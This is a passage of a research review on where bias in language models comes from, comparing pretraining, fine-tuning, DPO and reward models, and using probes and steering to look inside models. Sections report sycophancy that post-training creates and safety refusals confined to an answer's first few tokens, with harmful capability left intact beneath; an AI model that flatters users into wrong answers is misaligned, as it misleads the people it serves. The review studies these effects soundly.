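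The score rose most steeply in the first 7% of pretraining, while the model was learning basic language skills, and then levelled off. Fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning made little difference to the overall score, although scores for some kinds of stereotype shifted slightly. Larger versions with 7 and 13 billion parameters showed a similar pattern.

This is good evidence that stereotypes enter early, but weaker evidence that post-training doesn't change them. The test measures the probability a model assigns to a sentence, whereas post-training mostly teaches it how to answer users. A model could become much more careful in conversation while still assigning the same probabilities to two sentences about Italians. The experiments also included BBQ, which asks for answers, but early versions of the model often failed to give a valid answer.

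### Swapping the fine-tuning data

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, separated the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning by a method they call cross-tuning. They took two base models, OLMo-7B and Google's T5-11B, and the instruction dataset that each model's developers had used for fine-tuning. OLMo's dataset, Tulu-2, consists of conversations with an assistant. T5's dataset, Flan, covers more than 1,000 language tasks in a question-and-answer format. They fine-tuned each base model on each dataset three times with different random seeds, which produced 12 models.

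They then measured 32 cognitive biases. In the test for anchoring, for example, the model plays a manager who must decide what share of equipment to allocate to a project. A second version of the question first asks whether the manager intends to allocate more than 74%. The score is the difference between the two answers divided by the larger one, so a model that answers 50% without the anchor and 70% with it scores 20/70, or about 0.29. A positive score means the model shows the human bias, and a negative score means it leans the other way.

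Each model now had a list of 32 scores, and the researchers checked which models had similar lists. They grouped the models by base model, by instruction data and at random.

| Grouping | Silhouette score | Average distance within groups | Average distance between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| By base model | 0.104 | 1.183 | 1.327 |
| By instruction data | 0.028 | 1.235 | 1.282 |
| At random | 0.014 | 1.253 | 1.267 |

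The silhouette score is 1 if the groups are perfectly separate and about 0 if they overlap completely. Only the grouping by base model was statistically significant. When the researchers compared the models on individual scenarios instead of averages, the instruction data also had a significant effect, but the base model's effect was still larger (0.066 against 0.034).

Itzhak and colleagues conclude that pretraining is the main source of these biases. Pretraining did matter more than the instruction data, but a silhouette score of 0.104 is low. Their comparison of variation between and within groups implies that the base model accounted for about a fifth of the variation in bias scores and the instruction data for about a seventh, while a random split would account for nearly a tenth. Most of the variation therefore followed neither the base model nor the instruction data.

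The averages for individual biases show how differently they behaved.

| Bias | OLMo with Tulu-2 | OLMo with Flan | T5 with Tulu-2 | T5 with Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing effect | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | −0.20 | −0.23 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Endowment effect | −0.55 | −0.15 | −0.06 | −0.18 |
| Loss aversion | 0.19 | −0.09 | 0.17 | −0.02 |
| Mental accounting | −0.21 | 0.14 | 0.08 | −0.02 |
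| Stereotyping | 0.00 | 0.02 | −0.01 | −0.06 |

The framing effect, in which rewording the same facts changes the answer, depended on the base model. All six OLMo runs scored higher than all six T5 runs. Loss aversion, or giving losses more weight than equal gains, depended on the instruction data. It was positive in all six Tulu-2 runs and negative in five of the six Flan runs. Changing the dataset also shrank OLMo's endowment effect (overvaluing what one owns) by almost three quarters and changed the sign of its mental accounting (treating money differently according to arbitrary categories). Some sign changes may be noise, since OLMo's three Tulu-2 runs scored −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27 on status quo bias.

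Stereotyping was close to zero in all four combinations, so the experiment says little about where social prejudice comes from.

The study also leaves open what "arises in pretraining" means. Before any fine-tuning, both base models scored near zero for belief bias on valid arguments. After their original fine-tuning, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50. The researchers propose that pretraining leaves a latent bias and fine-tuning brings it out. The cross-tuned models support this, because the sign of their scores depended on the base model, not the fine-tuning dataset. But nobody measured the latent bias directly, and a base model that hardly understands the question will also score near zero.

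The design probably understates the effect of fine-tuning. To save computing, the researchers used LoRA and only 350,000 of Flan's 15 million examples. The original Flan-T5, which was fully fine-tuned on the whole dataset, scored 0.90 for favouring its own group and 0.86 for favouring the status quo, while the LoRA versions averaged 0.19 on both. However, six models that other teams had fully fine-tuned from Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B also grouped by base model. Each of the six shared instruction data with some of the others, but the teams' training methods were not matched.

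OLMo-7B and T5-11B also differ in size and design, so the results show that the base model matters but don't isolate the effect of its pretraining text. The main experiment used only supervised fine-tuning, so it didn't test whether human feedback would have corrected the biases.

### Reward models with inherited values

A reward model is supposed to supply that correction, but developers usually build it from a language model, which has its own preferences. Christian and colleagues examined ten leading reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and others on Google's Gemma. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded the score for every token in the model's vocabulary. They had earlier noticed that, of two reward models from the same developer with the same preference data, the one built on Gemma gave its highest scores to variants of "Love"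 and the one built on Llama to variants of "Freedom".

A systematic test used a list of words that psychologists associate with agency (individual goals, such as success and ability) or communion (relationships, such as family and friendship). Across 27 wordings of the question, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when the question asked for the worst thing ever. On average, five of the ten highest-scoring words for Gemma were about communion and none were about agency. For Llama, the averages were 3.7 and 2.3.

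The same difference appeared in the probabilities that the underlying language models gave to these words, both before and after their developers' post-training. To find the words on which two models differ most, the researchers treated one model as if RLHF had produced it from the other. The logarithm of the ratio between a word's two probabilities then serves as a reward. But that ratio can be enormous for junk that neither model would ever write, so they weighted it by the word's average probability:

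½(*p* + *q*) × (ln *q* − ln *p*),

where *p* is the word's probability in the first model and *q* its probability in the second. A word that falls from 40% to 10% scores about −0.35. A token that rises from one in a billion to one in ten million scores only 0.0000002, even though its probability has grown a hundredfold.

In the comparison from Gemma 2 2B to Llama 3.2 3B, "Freedom" scored highest among about 85,500 tokens, and "Love" scored second lowest, just above a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Llama 3 model with a Gemma 2 model, and the gap generally grew with model size.

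To test what happens when two base models receive the same feedback training, the researchers trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using identical comparisons and settings. With a dataset of about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between them narrowed early, stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training, and never closed. With subsets of another dataset, larger subsets left a smaller gap, and removing most of it took roughly 100,000 comparisons.

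Two further results suggest that 100,000 comparisons is not a general threshold. Reward models built on Qwen favoured communion even more strongly than Gemma's, and training on 100,000 comparisons did not close the gap between Qwen and either of the others. Another team trained Llama and Gemma versions of a reward model on more than 630,000 comparisons, and a large gap remained between them. That team's method was designed to preserve the language model's ability to generate text and may also have preserved its preferences, so the two experiments aren't directly comparable.

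The result matters because of how the bias could spread, even though a preference for "freedom" over "love" is hardly a prejudice and one-word answers are far from a normal conversation. In the odds formula, equal rewards preserve an answer's starting odds, but a preference inherited by the reward model makes the rewards unequal even when human raters are indifferent. At β = 10, a resulting difference of 0.1 points would multiply the odds by 2.7. A developer who builds the chat model and the reward model from the same base could therefore introduce the same bias twice. Replacing the KL penalty, as Xiao and colleagues propose, would address only the bias from the starting model.

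### Two base models, two kinds of feedback

*Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result in the chat models themselves. It examines the conflict between honesty and kindness. In a typical question, someone has baked a cake, an expert privately gives it one star out of five, and the model must choose what the expert would say from options such as "amazing" or "not amazing".

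The researchers used many such choices to estimate how much weight a model gives to being informative, to making the listener feel good, and to how the speaker comes across. They used a formula that psychologists had developed for human politeness. It resembles RLHF in that the probability of a remark grows exponentially with its weighted value to the speaker.

The experiments covered all eight combinations of two models (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct), two preference datasets, and two training methods (DPO and PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm). One dataset was Anthropic's helpful and harmless comparisons. The other, UltraFeedback, consists of AI judgements that reward truthfulness, honesty and following instructions.

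As expected, UltraFeedback made both models more informative, while Anthropic's feedback data made both give more weight to the listener's feelings. Most of the change came in the first quarter of training. But the two models generally did not converge. Qwen gave more weight to information than Llama did, whichever feedback and method the researchers used.

The choice of method made little difference to most of the values here. The exception was the formula's estimate of how honest or kind the speaker wants to seem, on a scale from 0 (entirely kind) to 1 (entirely informative). After PPO, all four combinations of model and data ended up at about 0.7. After DPO, Qwen was close to 1 and Llama remained lower.

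Both models had already been through their developers' post-training, so the lasting difference between them may not come from pretraining alone. Murthy and colleagues also ran each stage for only one pass through the data, and longer training might have brought the models closer together.

### Biases that feedback adds or amplifies

Preference training can also create a bias that the base model lacked. Nguyen (2026), in *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*, gave models a message in which a user says that a coin flip will decide between a harmless task and a harmful one. The message stops just before the result, and the model predicts the next word. Since the coin is fair, an unbiased model should give "heads" and "tails" equal probability on average. Each pair of tasks appeared in four versions so that any bias toward the word "heads" or toward the first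 task would cancel out.

Base models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families mostly assigned about equal probability to the two sides of the coin. Most post-trained versions assigned a higher probability to the side that led to the harmless task. Qwen 2.5 14B assigned about 83% to the harmless result and about 17% to the harmful one.

Nguyen then tested each published stage of two versions of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model. In the Instruct version, the bias was absent after pretraining and after supervised fine-tuning, and appeared at the DPO stage. In the Think version, which writes out its reasoning, the bias did not appear at any stage, even though that version also went through DPO. The results probably differ because the two versions learned from different comparisons. Instruct was trained on rankings of chat answers, and Think on pairs in which a stronger reasoning model's output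 was ranked above a weaker one's. This suggests that the content of the feedback matters more than the training method.

The bias is odd but harmless, and it comes from a preference that the developers wanted. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) shows how feedback could amplify an unwanted preference. This can happen because a comparison records which answer is better but not why. If a model's better answers also tend to contain an unwanted trait, raters will choose them for their quality, and the reward model may learn to reward the trait as well.

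To demonstrate this, the researchers prepared a model that gave good answers with an unwanted trait and poor answers without it. In the main test, the trait was a needless mention of a certain word. GPT-4.1 then ranked the model's answers by helpfulness and harmlessness. When two answers were otherwise similar, it usually chose the one without the word. Yet both PPO and DPO raised the share of answers containing the word from 19% to 100%. In a survey that used the same procedure, people's choices were skewed in the same way.

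The researchers also tested best-of-*N* sampling, in which a model writes several answers and the reward model picks one. This made nine other traits more common, including sexist claims and promotion of particular brands. The increase depended on the link between the traits and quality.

| Link between the trait and quality | Answers with the trait, one sample | Answers with the trait, best of 16 |
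|---|---|---|
| Strong | 20% | 60% |
| Weak | 11% | 33% |
| Negligible | – | No increase |

An unbiased reward model did not prevent the problem. Four independent reward models all favoured answers without the word when the content was similar, but they still scored the answers with it higher because those answers were better. Other remedies reduced the bias but gave smaller gains in quality. With two specialised reward models, the trait appeared in at most 59% and 67% of answers, but the trained models beat the original in only 64% and 70% of comparisons. With a reward model that let the trait reach 100%, the figure was more than 90%.

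Hahm and colleagues deliberately built the link between bias and quality, and they say it is an open question whether such a link arises in ordinary training. It could plausibly arise with stereotypes. A model that has read far more stories about female nurses than male ones might write slightly better stories about female nurses. Raters who care only about the writing would then favour the stereotype without intending to. Developers could check for this by comparing the quality of stereotyped and unstereotyped answers before they collect any feedback.

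### From pretraining to a classifier

Before chat models became common, researchers studied the same question with classifiers. They usually took a pretrained model such as RoBERTa and fine-tuned it for a single task. This let them trace a bias through to the model's decisions.

Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, continued pretraining RoBERTa and GPT-2 on six collections of left-wing, right-wing or neutral text from either news sites or Reddit. They had filtered out hate speech, so any effect would come from ordinary political writing. They then gave the models the Political Compass, a 62-statement questionnaire that places people on a social and an economic scale, each from −10 to 10.

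The models generally shifted toward the political leaning of the text they were trained on. The largest shift came from left-wing Reddit posts, which moved RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 (conservative) to −3.03 (liberal). Most shifts were much smaller, and training for longer or on more text did not push the models to the extremes.

Next, the researchers fine-tuned the left-wing and right-wing versions of RoBERTa on identical data to detect hate speech and misinformation. Overall accuracy on hate speech hardly differed, but the versions made different errors. The version trained on left-wing news scored 89.9% on hate speech against Black people and 86.2% on hate speech against white people, while the version trained on right-wing Reddit posts scored 88.0% and 86.9%. Left-wing versions were also stricter about misinformation from right-wing media and more lenient towards left-wing media,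 while right-wing versions did the opposite. Because everything else was the same, this is strong evidence that a political lean in the training text can survive fine-tuning and affect decisions, although the differences were small.

Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, came to almost the opposite conclusion. They fine-tuned RoBERTa to identify people's occupations from online biographies and to detect toxic comments on Wikipedia. Before fine-tuning, they altered its biases by adding random noise to its word representations or, for the occupation task, by removing the part associated with gender. They also tested a version with no pretraining.

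These changes had little effect on the finished classifiers. Even after the gender correction, the occupation classifier was 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon whose biography used "he" as one whose biography used "she". The composition of the fine-tuning data predicted bias much better. Where an occupation's share of biographies with "she" was 10% higher, the classifier's success rate for women relative to men was about 6.5% higher.

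That is only a correlation. When Steed and colleagues acted on it by evening out the number of men and women in each occupation, the pretrained classifier's bias hardly changed. They suggest this is because equal numbers don't change what the biographies say about men and women.

In the toxicity task, the researchers deleted from the fine-tuning data every comment that mentioned certain groups. The pretrained classifier still had nearly the same pattern of bias, and rated the single word "gay" as toxic. Without pretraining, the classifier no longer showed the original pattern, but it developed the same biases when the fine-tuning data included just a few mentions of a group. Either stage could therefore produce the bias by itself, which would explain why cleaning up only one of them had so little effect.

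Another experiment from that period gave more encouraging results for early correction. *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) describes training a model to be less biased on one task and then fine-tuning it normally on another. Steed and colleagues, citing this work, say the extra step can reduce bias in the later task. That step corrected the whole model through further training, whereas their own gender correction changed only RoBERTa's representations of words and so may have missed much of what the model had learned.

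### Why the answers differ

The type of task explains much of the disagreement. A classifier is fine-tuned on many thousands of labelled examples of the exact decision that researchers later test, so this data directly influences the result. A chat model's post-training covers a wide range of requests but may never include the tested decision. When it doesn't, the base model's tendencies have more influence, as they did for most of the values that Murthy and colleagues measured.

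The content of the later training matters for the same reason. Olmo's Instruct version acquired a preference for harmless tasks from comparisons of chat answers, but the Think version, trained on comparisons of reasoning, did not. Barnhart and colleagues' preference data did not train Llama 3 to treat two dialects alike, and its dialect bias largely remained. These results suggest that post-training changes the biases its examples relate to, whether or not the developer intended it, and has much less effect on others.

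The amount of training is harder to assess. RoBERTa was trained on Feng's partisan text after its original pretraining and just before fine-tuning. Text mixed in from the start might have had a weaker or more lasting effect. Researchers have also mostly used short, cheap fine-tuning, which makes the base model look more important than it would after a company's full post-training. Olmo 3's developers used about 260,000 preference prompts, well above the 100,000 comparisons that removed most of the gap between Llama and Gemma. By that standard, a commercial developer could remove some inherited differences unintentionally, but the results for Qwen suggest that others would remain.

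### Whether the results apply to the largest models

The experiments that gave different base models the same training all used models with at most 11 billion parameters. Evidence about larger models comes from testing ones that companies had already trained. The difference between Llama and Gemma over "freedom" and "love" generally grew with size, up to 70 billion parameters. The preference for harmless tasks also grew with size, up to 72 billion, with one exception. Size alone therefore seems unlikely to remove either an inherited bias or one that post-training has added.

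Larger models may be harder to change with a small amount of fine-tuning. Nguyen tested models that other researchers had fine-tuned on harmful advice about subjects such as extreme sports and risky investments. The fine-tuning reversed the preference for harmless tasks in Llama 3.1 8B, reduced it sharply in Qwen 2.5 14B, and reduced it only modestly in Qwen 2.5 32B. The trend could have other causes, since the comparison covers only three models from two families.

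Frontier models also go through much more reinforcement learning than any model in these experiments, often on mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer. Experiments on small models that never had that training can't show how it affects social bias. The companies could find out by giving an old and a new base model the same post-training and sending both the same job applications. If only the new one favoured applicants with Black-sounding names, the reversal Gao and colleagues found would be due to changes in the base model. If both did, newer post-training would be the more likely cause.

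## Measurements inside models: is the bias gone or disconnected?

Training experiments can identify the stage that produces a bias, but they can't show what has happened inside a model whose answers now look fair. The model may have lost the association, or it may have kept it and stopped acting on it. When a model's weights are public, researchers can look for the association directly by recording and changing the model's internal states while it processes text. Karvonen and Marks used this access to correct models' hiring decisions. Others have used it to compare models before and after post-training.

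### Four methods and what each can prove

A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads a concept from a model's internal states. For Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, the concept was political party, the text was 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress, and the model was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small post-trained model from Meta. At each layer, the model's state for a tweet is a list of 4,096 numbers, *h*. The probe learns a weight for each number and adds up the products:

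*s* = *h*₁*w*₁ + *h*₂*w*₂ + … + *h*₄₀₉₆*w*₄₀₉₆

A high score *s* means Republican and a low score means Democratic. The weights define an activation direction for party, like the ones Karvonen and Marks found for race and gender. In the first few layers, the probes did little better than chance. At layer 18 of 32, a random Republican tweet scored higher than a random Democratic one 94.5% of the time.

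When Tam asked the model directly for the author's party, it was right 64.4% of the time. Tam infers from the gap between this figure and the probe's accuracy that the model holds more partisan information than its answers show. But the two figures measure different things, and the probe was trained on labelled tweets while the model answered without any. Holding partisan information is also not in itself a prejudice.

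A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each internal state as a sum of a few parts, called features, from a large dictionary. Tam's dictionary had 32,768 features, of which 64 could be active at once. Researchers name a feature by reading the texts that activate it most, so the label is a judgement that can be wrong.

Probes and autoencoders only measure a model's internal states, so researchers have to change a state to find out whether it affects the answer. In activation patching, they copy a state from one run of the model into another and see how the output changes. In steering, they add a direction to the state or subtract one from it while the model generates text.

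| Method | What a positive result shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | The states contain information about the concept | Whether the model uses that information |
| Sparse autoencoder | Which features are active on a given text | Whether the labels are right, and whether the concept is spread over many features |
| Activation patching | The copied state influences the answer | Whether it has the same influence on other prompts |
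| Steering | Moving the state along the direction changes the answer | Whether states ever move that far in normal use |

### Toxic neurons that survive training

Each layer of a language model contains thousands of neurons. An active neuron adds a fixed list of numbers, scaled by how active it is, to the model's internal state. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, looked for neurons that make toxic words more likely in GPT-2 Medium, an early OpenAI model. They trained a probe on about 560,000 labelled online comments, then picked the 128 neurons whose contributions were closest to the probe's direction. Some promoted swear words and others promoted words such as "idiots" or "disgrace". Subtracting the contribution of one of these neurons lowered the model's average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305.

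The researchers then trained the model with DPO on pairs of toxic and harmless text, and its toxicity fell to 0.208. But the weights barely changed. Every part of the network, including the toxic neurons, scored above 0.99 for similarity to its weights before training, where 1 means an identical direction. Small changes throughout the network altered the states that reached the toxic neurons, so the same prompts activated them less. Lee and colleagues conclude that DPO bypassed the model's ability to write toxic text without removing it.

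In the later paper *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), including Lee, dispute how much these neurons matter. They used activation patching on four models, setting selected neurons in each pre-DPO model to their activity levels after DPO. If the toxic neurons explained the effect, patching them alone should lower toxicity about as much as DPO does.

| Model | Toxicity before DPO | After DPO | Only the 256 most toxic neurons patched | All neurons with a less toxic contribution patched |
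|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 0.139 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 0.278 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 0.260 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 0.138 |

The toxic neurons accounted for 2.5% to 24% of the reduction in toxicity. The rest came from small shifts across the whole network. DPO made slightly more than half of all neurons contribute less to toxicity and the others contribute more, and the improvement was the net effect.

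Both teams found that DPO left the toxic neurons almost unchanged, so Lee's main conclusion stands, at least for short training runs on small models. A company's post-training is much heavier and might change the weights more. But Du (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, found a similar pattern in fully post-trained models. Post-training did not change where the models store facts, and it barely changed the direction that separates true statements from false ones, but it did change the direction for refusal. Post-training seems to change what a model refuses to do more than what it knows.

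### Refusals and the first few words

Safety training may mainly affect how an answer begins. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, gave 330 harmful instructions to chat models from 2023 and 2024. Llama 2 7B Chat began its answer with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and Google's Gemma 7B began with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time.

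The researchers then started the base models' answers with a refusal. With the opening "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma. These models had no safety training, but they had learned from ordinary text that someone who begins by refusing rarely goes on to help. Post-training therefore has to teach a model little more than to begin with a refusal.

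To see whether developers' training had taken this shortcut, Qi and colleagues compared each chat model's next-token probabilities with its base model's at every position in a set of harmful answers. The KL divergence was large for the first few tokens and much smaller after that. The KL penalty in RLHF helps explain this, because changing only a few opening words can earn the reward while incurring little penalty. The reward model also scores only what the language model writes. Once the model reliably opens with a refusal, it hardly ever writes the later part of a harmful answer, so training rarely penalises that part. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, a 2025 paper, proposes a further reason, that the training signal is strongest at early tokens because they affect every later prediction.

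Newer studies confirm the pattern for standard methods and suggest that developers can avoid it. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared ordinary DPO with a version that presents training examples in stages. Across three models, the staged version suppressed unsafe answers about three times as strongly in total, and 2.7 times as strongly between the 20th and 100th tokens. *SAVeR²* (2026) trained models to reason about safety before answering. The trained models differed from their base models throughout the answer on safety prompts, but differed little on general prompts.

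A model's behaviour also doesn't fully show what it detects. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that the internal signal that a text is harmful grows stronger as a harmful answer continues. Probes could read this signal clearly at the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn, but much less clearly at the words of the answer. The model can therefore recognise harm beyond the first few tokens, even if its habit of refusing is mostly confined to them. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, argues that evidence of this kind supports the idea that refusal is a fairly separate component in some models, but doesn't show that safety as a whole is an added filter.

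For social bias, the more important limit is that refusal often isn't involved. A model that answers "yes" or "no" to a job application never produces the kind of opening that this training changes.

### Partisan structure in Llama 3.1

Political lean is a better test of hidden bias, because post-trained models usually discuss politics rather than refuse. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) gave 84 unfinished sentences to Llama 3.1 8B before and after post-training. Some were political, such as "Abortion access in America should be...", and others were about history, science or everyday matters like cooking a steak. Tam scored the models' layer-18 states along the partisan direction from the congressional tweets.

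| | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | −0.500 | −0.011 |
| Highest score | 1.253 | 0.388 |
| Range | 1.753 | 0.399 |
| Standard deviation | 0.235 | 0.070 |
| Different autoencoder features active | 706 | 244 |

Post-training cut the range of scores more than fourfold, and the model's completions changed too. The base model completed a sentence about the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, as if it were the foundation, and used "we" when completing one about the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). The post-trained model described both organisations from the outside and listed their positions.

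Tam also identified five autoencoder features that seemed to represent partisan talking points. They were occasionally active in the base model but never in the post-trained one. When Tam steered both models along two of these features, the base model called diversity programmes "a joke" or praised them, depending on the feature, while the post-trained model kept giving balanced descriptions. Tam concludes that post-training left the partisan structure in place but cut its connection to the output.

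The range exaggerates the change, because the base model's highest score comes from the Heritage Foundation prompt alone. Tam's published figures imply that without that prompt, the base model's standard deviation would be about 0.20, still nearly three times the post-trained model's. Some of the narrowing may also have little to do with politics. The post-trained model writes almost everything in the same formal style, and one feature linked to numbered lists and citations was the largest contributor to its partisan score on 83 of the 84 prompts. That feature scores as Republican only because the Republicans in the tweet collection used the format more, so a probe labeled as measuring partisanship can end up measuring formatting.

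A more serious weakness is that Tam trained the probe only on the post-trained model. The probe shows that this model has a partisan direction, but not that the base model had the same one. Tam acknowledges that the base model's scores can't be read as Republican or Democratic without a probe trained on that model, although its completions did tend to match the scores. The claim that an old structure survived post-training is therefore plausible but unproven.

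Post-training made the model much less sensitive to partisan signals, but "cut" is also too strong a word, because steering along the partisan direction still changes its output. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam steered the same post-trained model along the whole direction, and it took opposite positions on Medicare and the minimum wage depending on which way it was pushed. It also invented quotations from real politicians. In the later experiment, steering along single features moved the partisan score only about an eighth as far as an equal push along the whole direction. Removing the direction didn't reliably produce neutral text. One completion about Medicare still sounded conservative and one about the Supreme Court still sounded liberal, which suggests that no single direction captures everything the model has learned about party.

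Both papers study one small model. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) provides some further support. It tested seven post-trained models in 14 languages and shifted political answers by changing internal states, but it didn't test whether the lean came from pretraining. Another limitation is that Meta post-trained Llama 3.1 with supervised fine-tuning, selection of the best sampled answers, and DPO, but no reinforcement learning. DPO and RLHF have the same optimum in theory, so the result could well hold for RLHF, but nobody has repeated the comparison on a model that went through the long reinforcement learning now common at large companies.

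### When "black" is only a colour

Suppressing a concept can also disable the guardrail that depends on it. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) compared Llama 3 70B before and after post-training. With an explicit prompt, the researchers asked whether the model agreed that "black" was related to a revolver, for example, and "white" to a wallet. With an implicit prompt, they only asked it to pair the words, much like the word-sorting test Bai and colleagues gave GPT-4. Other pairs contrasted guilty with innocent phrases and negative with positive traits.

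| Test | Base model | Post-trained model | Unbiased result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 49.6% | 8.1% | 0% |
| Implicit, "black" and "white" | 64.1% | 91.4% | 50% |
| Implicit, prompt mentions colour | – | 93.6% | 50% |
| Implicit, names such as DeShawn and Jake | – | 38.5% | 50% |

Post-training nearly eliminated the model's agreement with the stereotypes but made it much more likely to pair "black" with the bad word. Sun and colleagues suspected that the post-trained model read "black" as a colour, so the word did not trigger its training against racial bias.

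They tested this in the smaller Llama 3 8B by activation patching. They asked the model whether a blank referred to race or colour, and replaced the state at the blank with the state for "black" or "white" from one of the pairing prompts. The score was the rise in the probability of "colour" minus the rise in the probability of "race". The post-trained model scored 0.188, almost the same as on prompts openly about colour (0.189) and far from its score for names (−0.345). The base model scored −0.022, so it treated the two meanings as about equally likely.

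An intervention gave this explanation some support. When the researchers replaced the states for "black" and "white" with states from a text that was plainly about race, the share of biased pairings fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. The replacement worked best in the early layers and had little or no effect in the late ones. Fine-tuning the model on 431 examples that treated the words as racial terms reduced the share to 42.4%. When they restricted that training to the early layers, explicit bias also fell, from 61.1% to 11.5%.

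That 61.1% is a problem for the theory. Sun and colleagues measured the main behavioural result on the 70B model but took their internal measurements on the 8B model, which agreed with most of the racial stereotypes even when asked openly. The 8B model's guardrail was already weak, so the fine-tuning may have taught it a new response to race instead of triggering one it already had. Replacing the states is the cleaner test, and it removed only a little over half of the bias, measured as distance from the neutral 50%.

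When tested with names, the post-trained model paired the Black person with the bad word only 38.5% of the time, below the neutral 50%, so its prejudice against the word "black" didn't carry over to people with typically Black names. Sun and colleagues count the colour pairings as bias because a reader could reasonably take them as racial. That is a fair reason to avoid such output, but the headline figure is weak evidence that post-training makes a model more hostile to Black people. The more general finding, that guardrails depend on the model recognising the situation, has better support. *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026) found that post-trained models suppress stereotypes in tasks that look like bias tests but not in other tasks, and Hofmann and colleagues found that dialect prejudice survived in the models they tested.

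### Equal decisions, different internal states

If a model already treats groups equally, it's less clear that a difference in its internal states matters. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, a preliminary study by Tripathy and Buckmann of the Bank of England (2026), tested Gemma 3 12B on 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in the applicant's name. The model approved 27.27% of applicants with typically white names and 27.13% of those with typically Black names. It gave the two applicants different answers in only 22 pairs.

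The average difference between the model's internal states for Black and white applicants grew from almost nothing in the first layer to about 1,200 units in the second-to-last, then dropped to about 8 in the last. Adding this difference to the states of approved white applicants in the middle layers turned nearly all 32 approvals in the test into rejections. Subtracting it from the states of rejected Black applicants changed few decisions. In Qwen2.5 14B, by contrast, approvals for Black applicants were the easiest to overturn. Differences between names from the same racial group had much less effect, so the model was responding to more than a change of name.

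Tripathy and Buckmann see this as a hidden bias that the model suppresses, but their strongest steering pushes were 40 times the average difference between the groups. At its natural size, the difference left the decisions equal. It grew across layers, but the states grew too, and the difference was about 1% of their size both at layer 24 and near its peak. The study shows that a large enough push along this direction can change decisions, but it can't show that post-training suppressed an earlier bias, because the base version of Gemma approved every application.

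The study also suggests that autoencoders can miss information a model contains. The researchers searched for a feature that represented race and found none, even though steering with the racial difference worked. The information may have been spread over too many features, or the autoencoder's dictionary may have been too small.

Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, examined a more specific judgement, that of competence. They averaged a model's states for sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years", subtracted the average for sentences by beginners, and treated the result as a direction for expertise. Steering against it lowered the share of job applicants the model would hire from 95.3% to 41.2% for Llama 3 8B and from 78.4% to 52.7% for Gemma 2 9B. The direction therefore has some connection to decisions about competence.

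The researchers then added a user's race, gender or income to otherwise identical questions. They report that these details changed the internal expertise score more than the reading level of the answers. The evidence is strongest for income, which affected both. It is doubtful for race and gender, because the researchers describe systematic differences in the text but state in a figure caption that none were significant. Stating the user's occupation usually reduced the gaps, as it should if the model was guessing at expertise from poor evidence. The researchers did not compare a base model with its post-trained version, so these results don't show whether training hid the difference.

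### A bias that post-training created

Post-training can add a bias rather than cover up an older one. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* tested the base and post-trained versions of five models with seven kinds of cue that can move a model from a right answer to a wrong one, such as a user's hint or a misleading example. Llama's base version switched to the wrong answer 11 times, and its post-trained version about 5,950 times. In three of the other families, the base version switched less than 4% as often as the post-trained one. Qwen was the exception, perhaps because its pretraining text included material from earlier post-trained models.

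The base models might have had the tendency internally without acting on it, so the researchers trained probes on each base model's own states, the step missing from Tam's study. To check that the probes weren't just detecting hard questions, they ran them on versions of the questions without the misleading cue. In the four families other than Qwen, the cue improved the probes' accuracy score by 0.01 to 0.09. In the post-trained models, the bias directions outperformed random ones by 0.20 to 0.31. The directions in the base and post-trained models hardly matched, with similarities of 0.04 to 0.10 on a scale where 1 is identical.

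Subtracting the direction from the post-trained models corrected between 7% and 20% of the errors, while subtracting a random direction corrected less than 5%. The direction therefore affected the behaviour but explained only part of it. Feedback training could plausibly create sycophancy, since raters may reward agreement, but pretraining text is a much more obvious source of a racial stereotype.

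### Whether "mask" is the right word

Lee, Qi and Tam all say post-training leaves older material underneath, and Tam calls the result a mask. In an article published a month after Tam's, Lin rejects the idea that RLHF is a removable filter over a neutral core. He argues that post-training changes the weights that store knowledge, but does not support this with measurements of his own.

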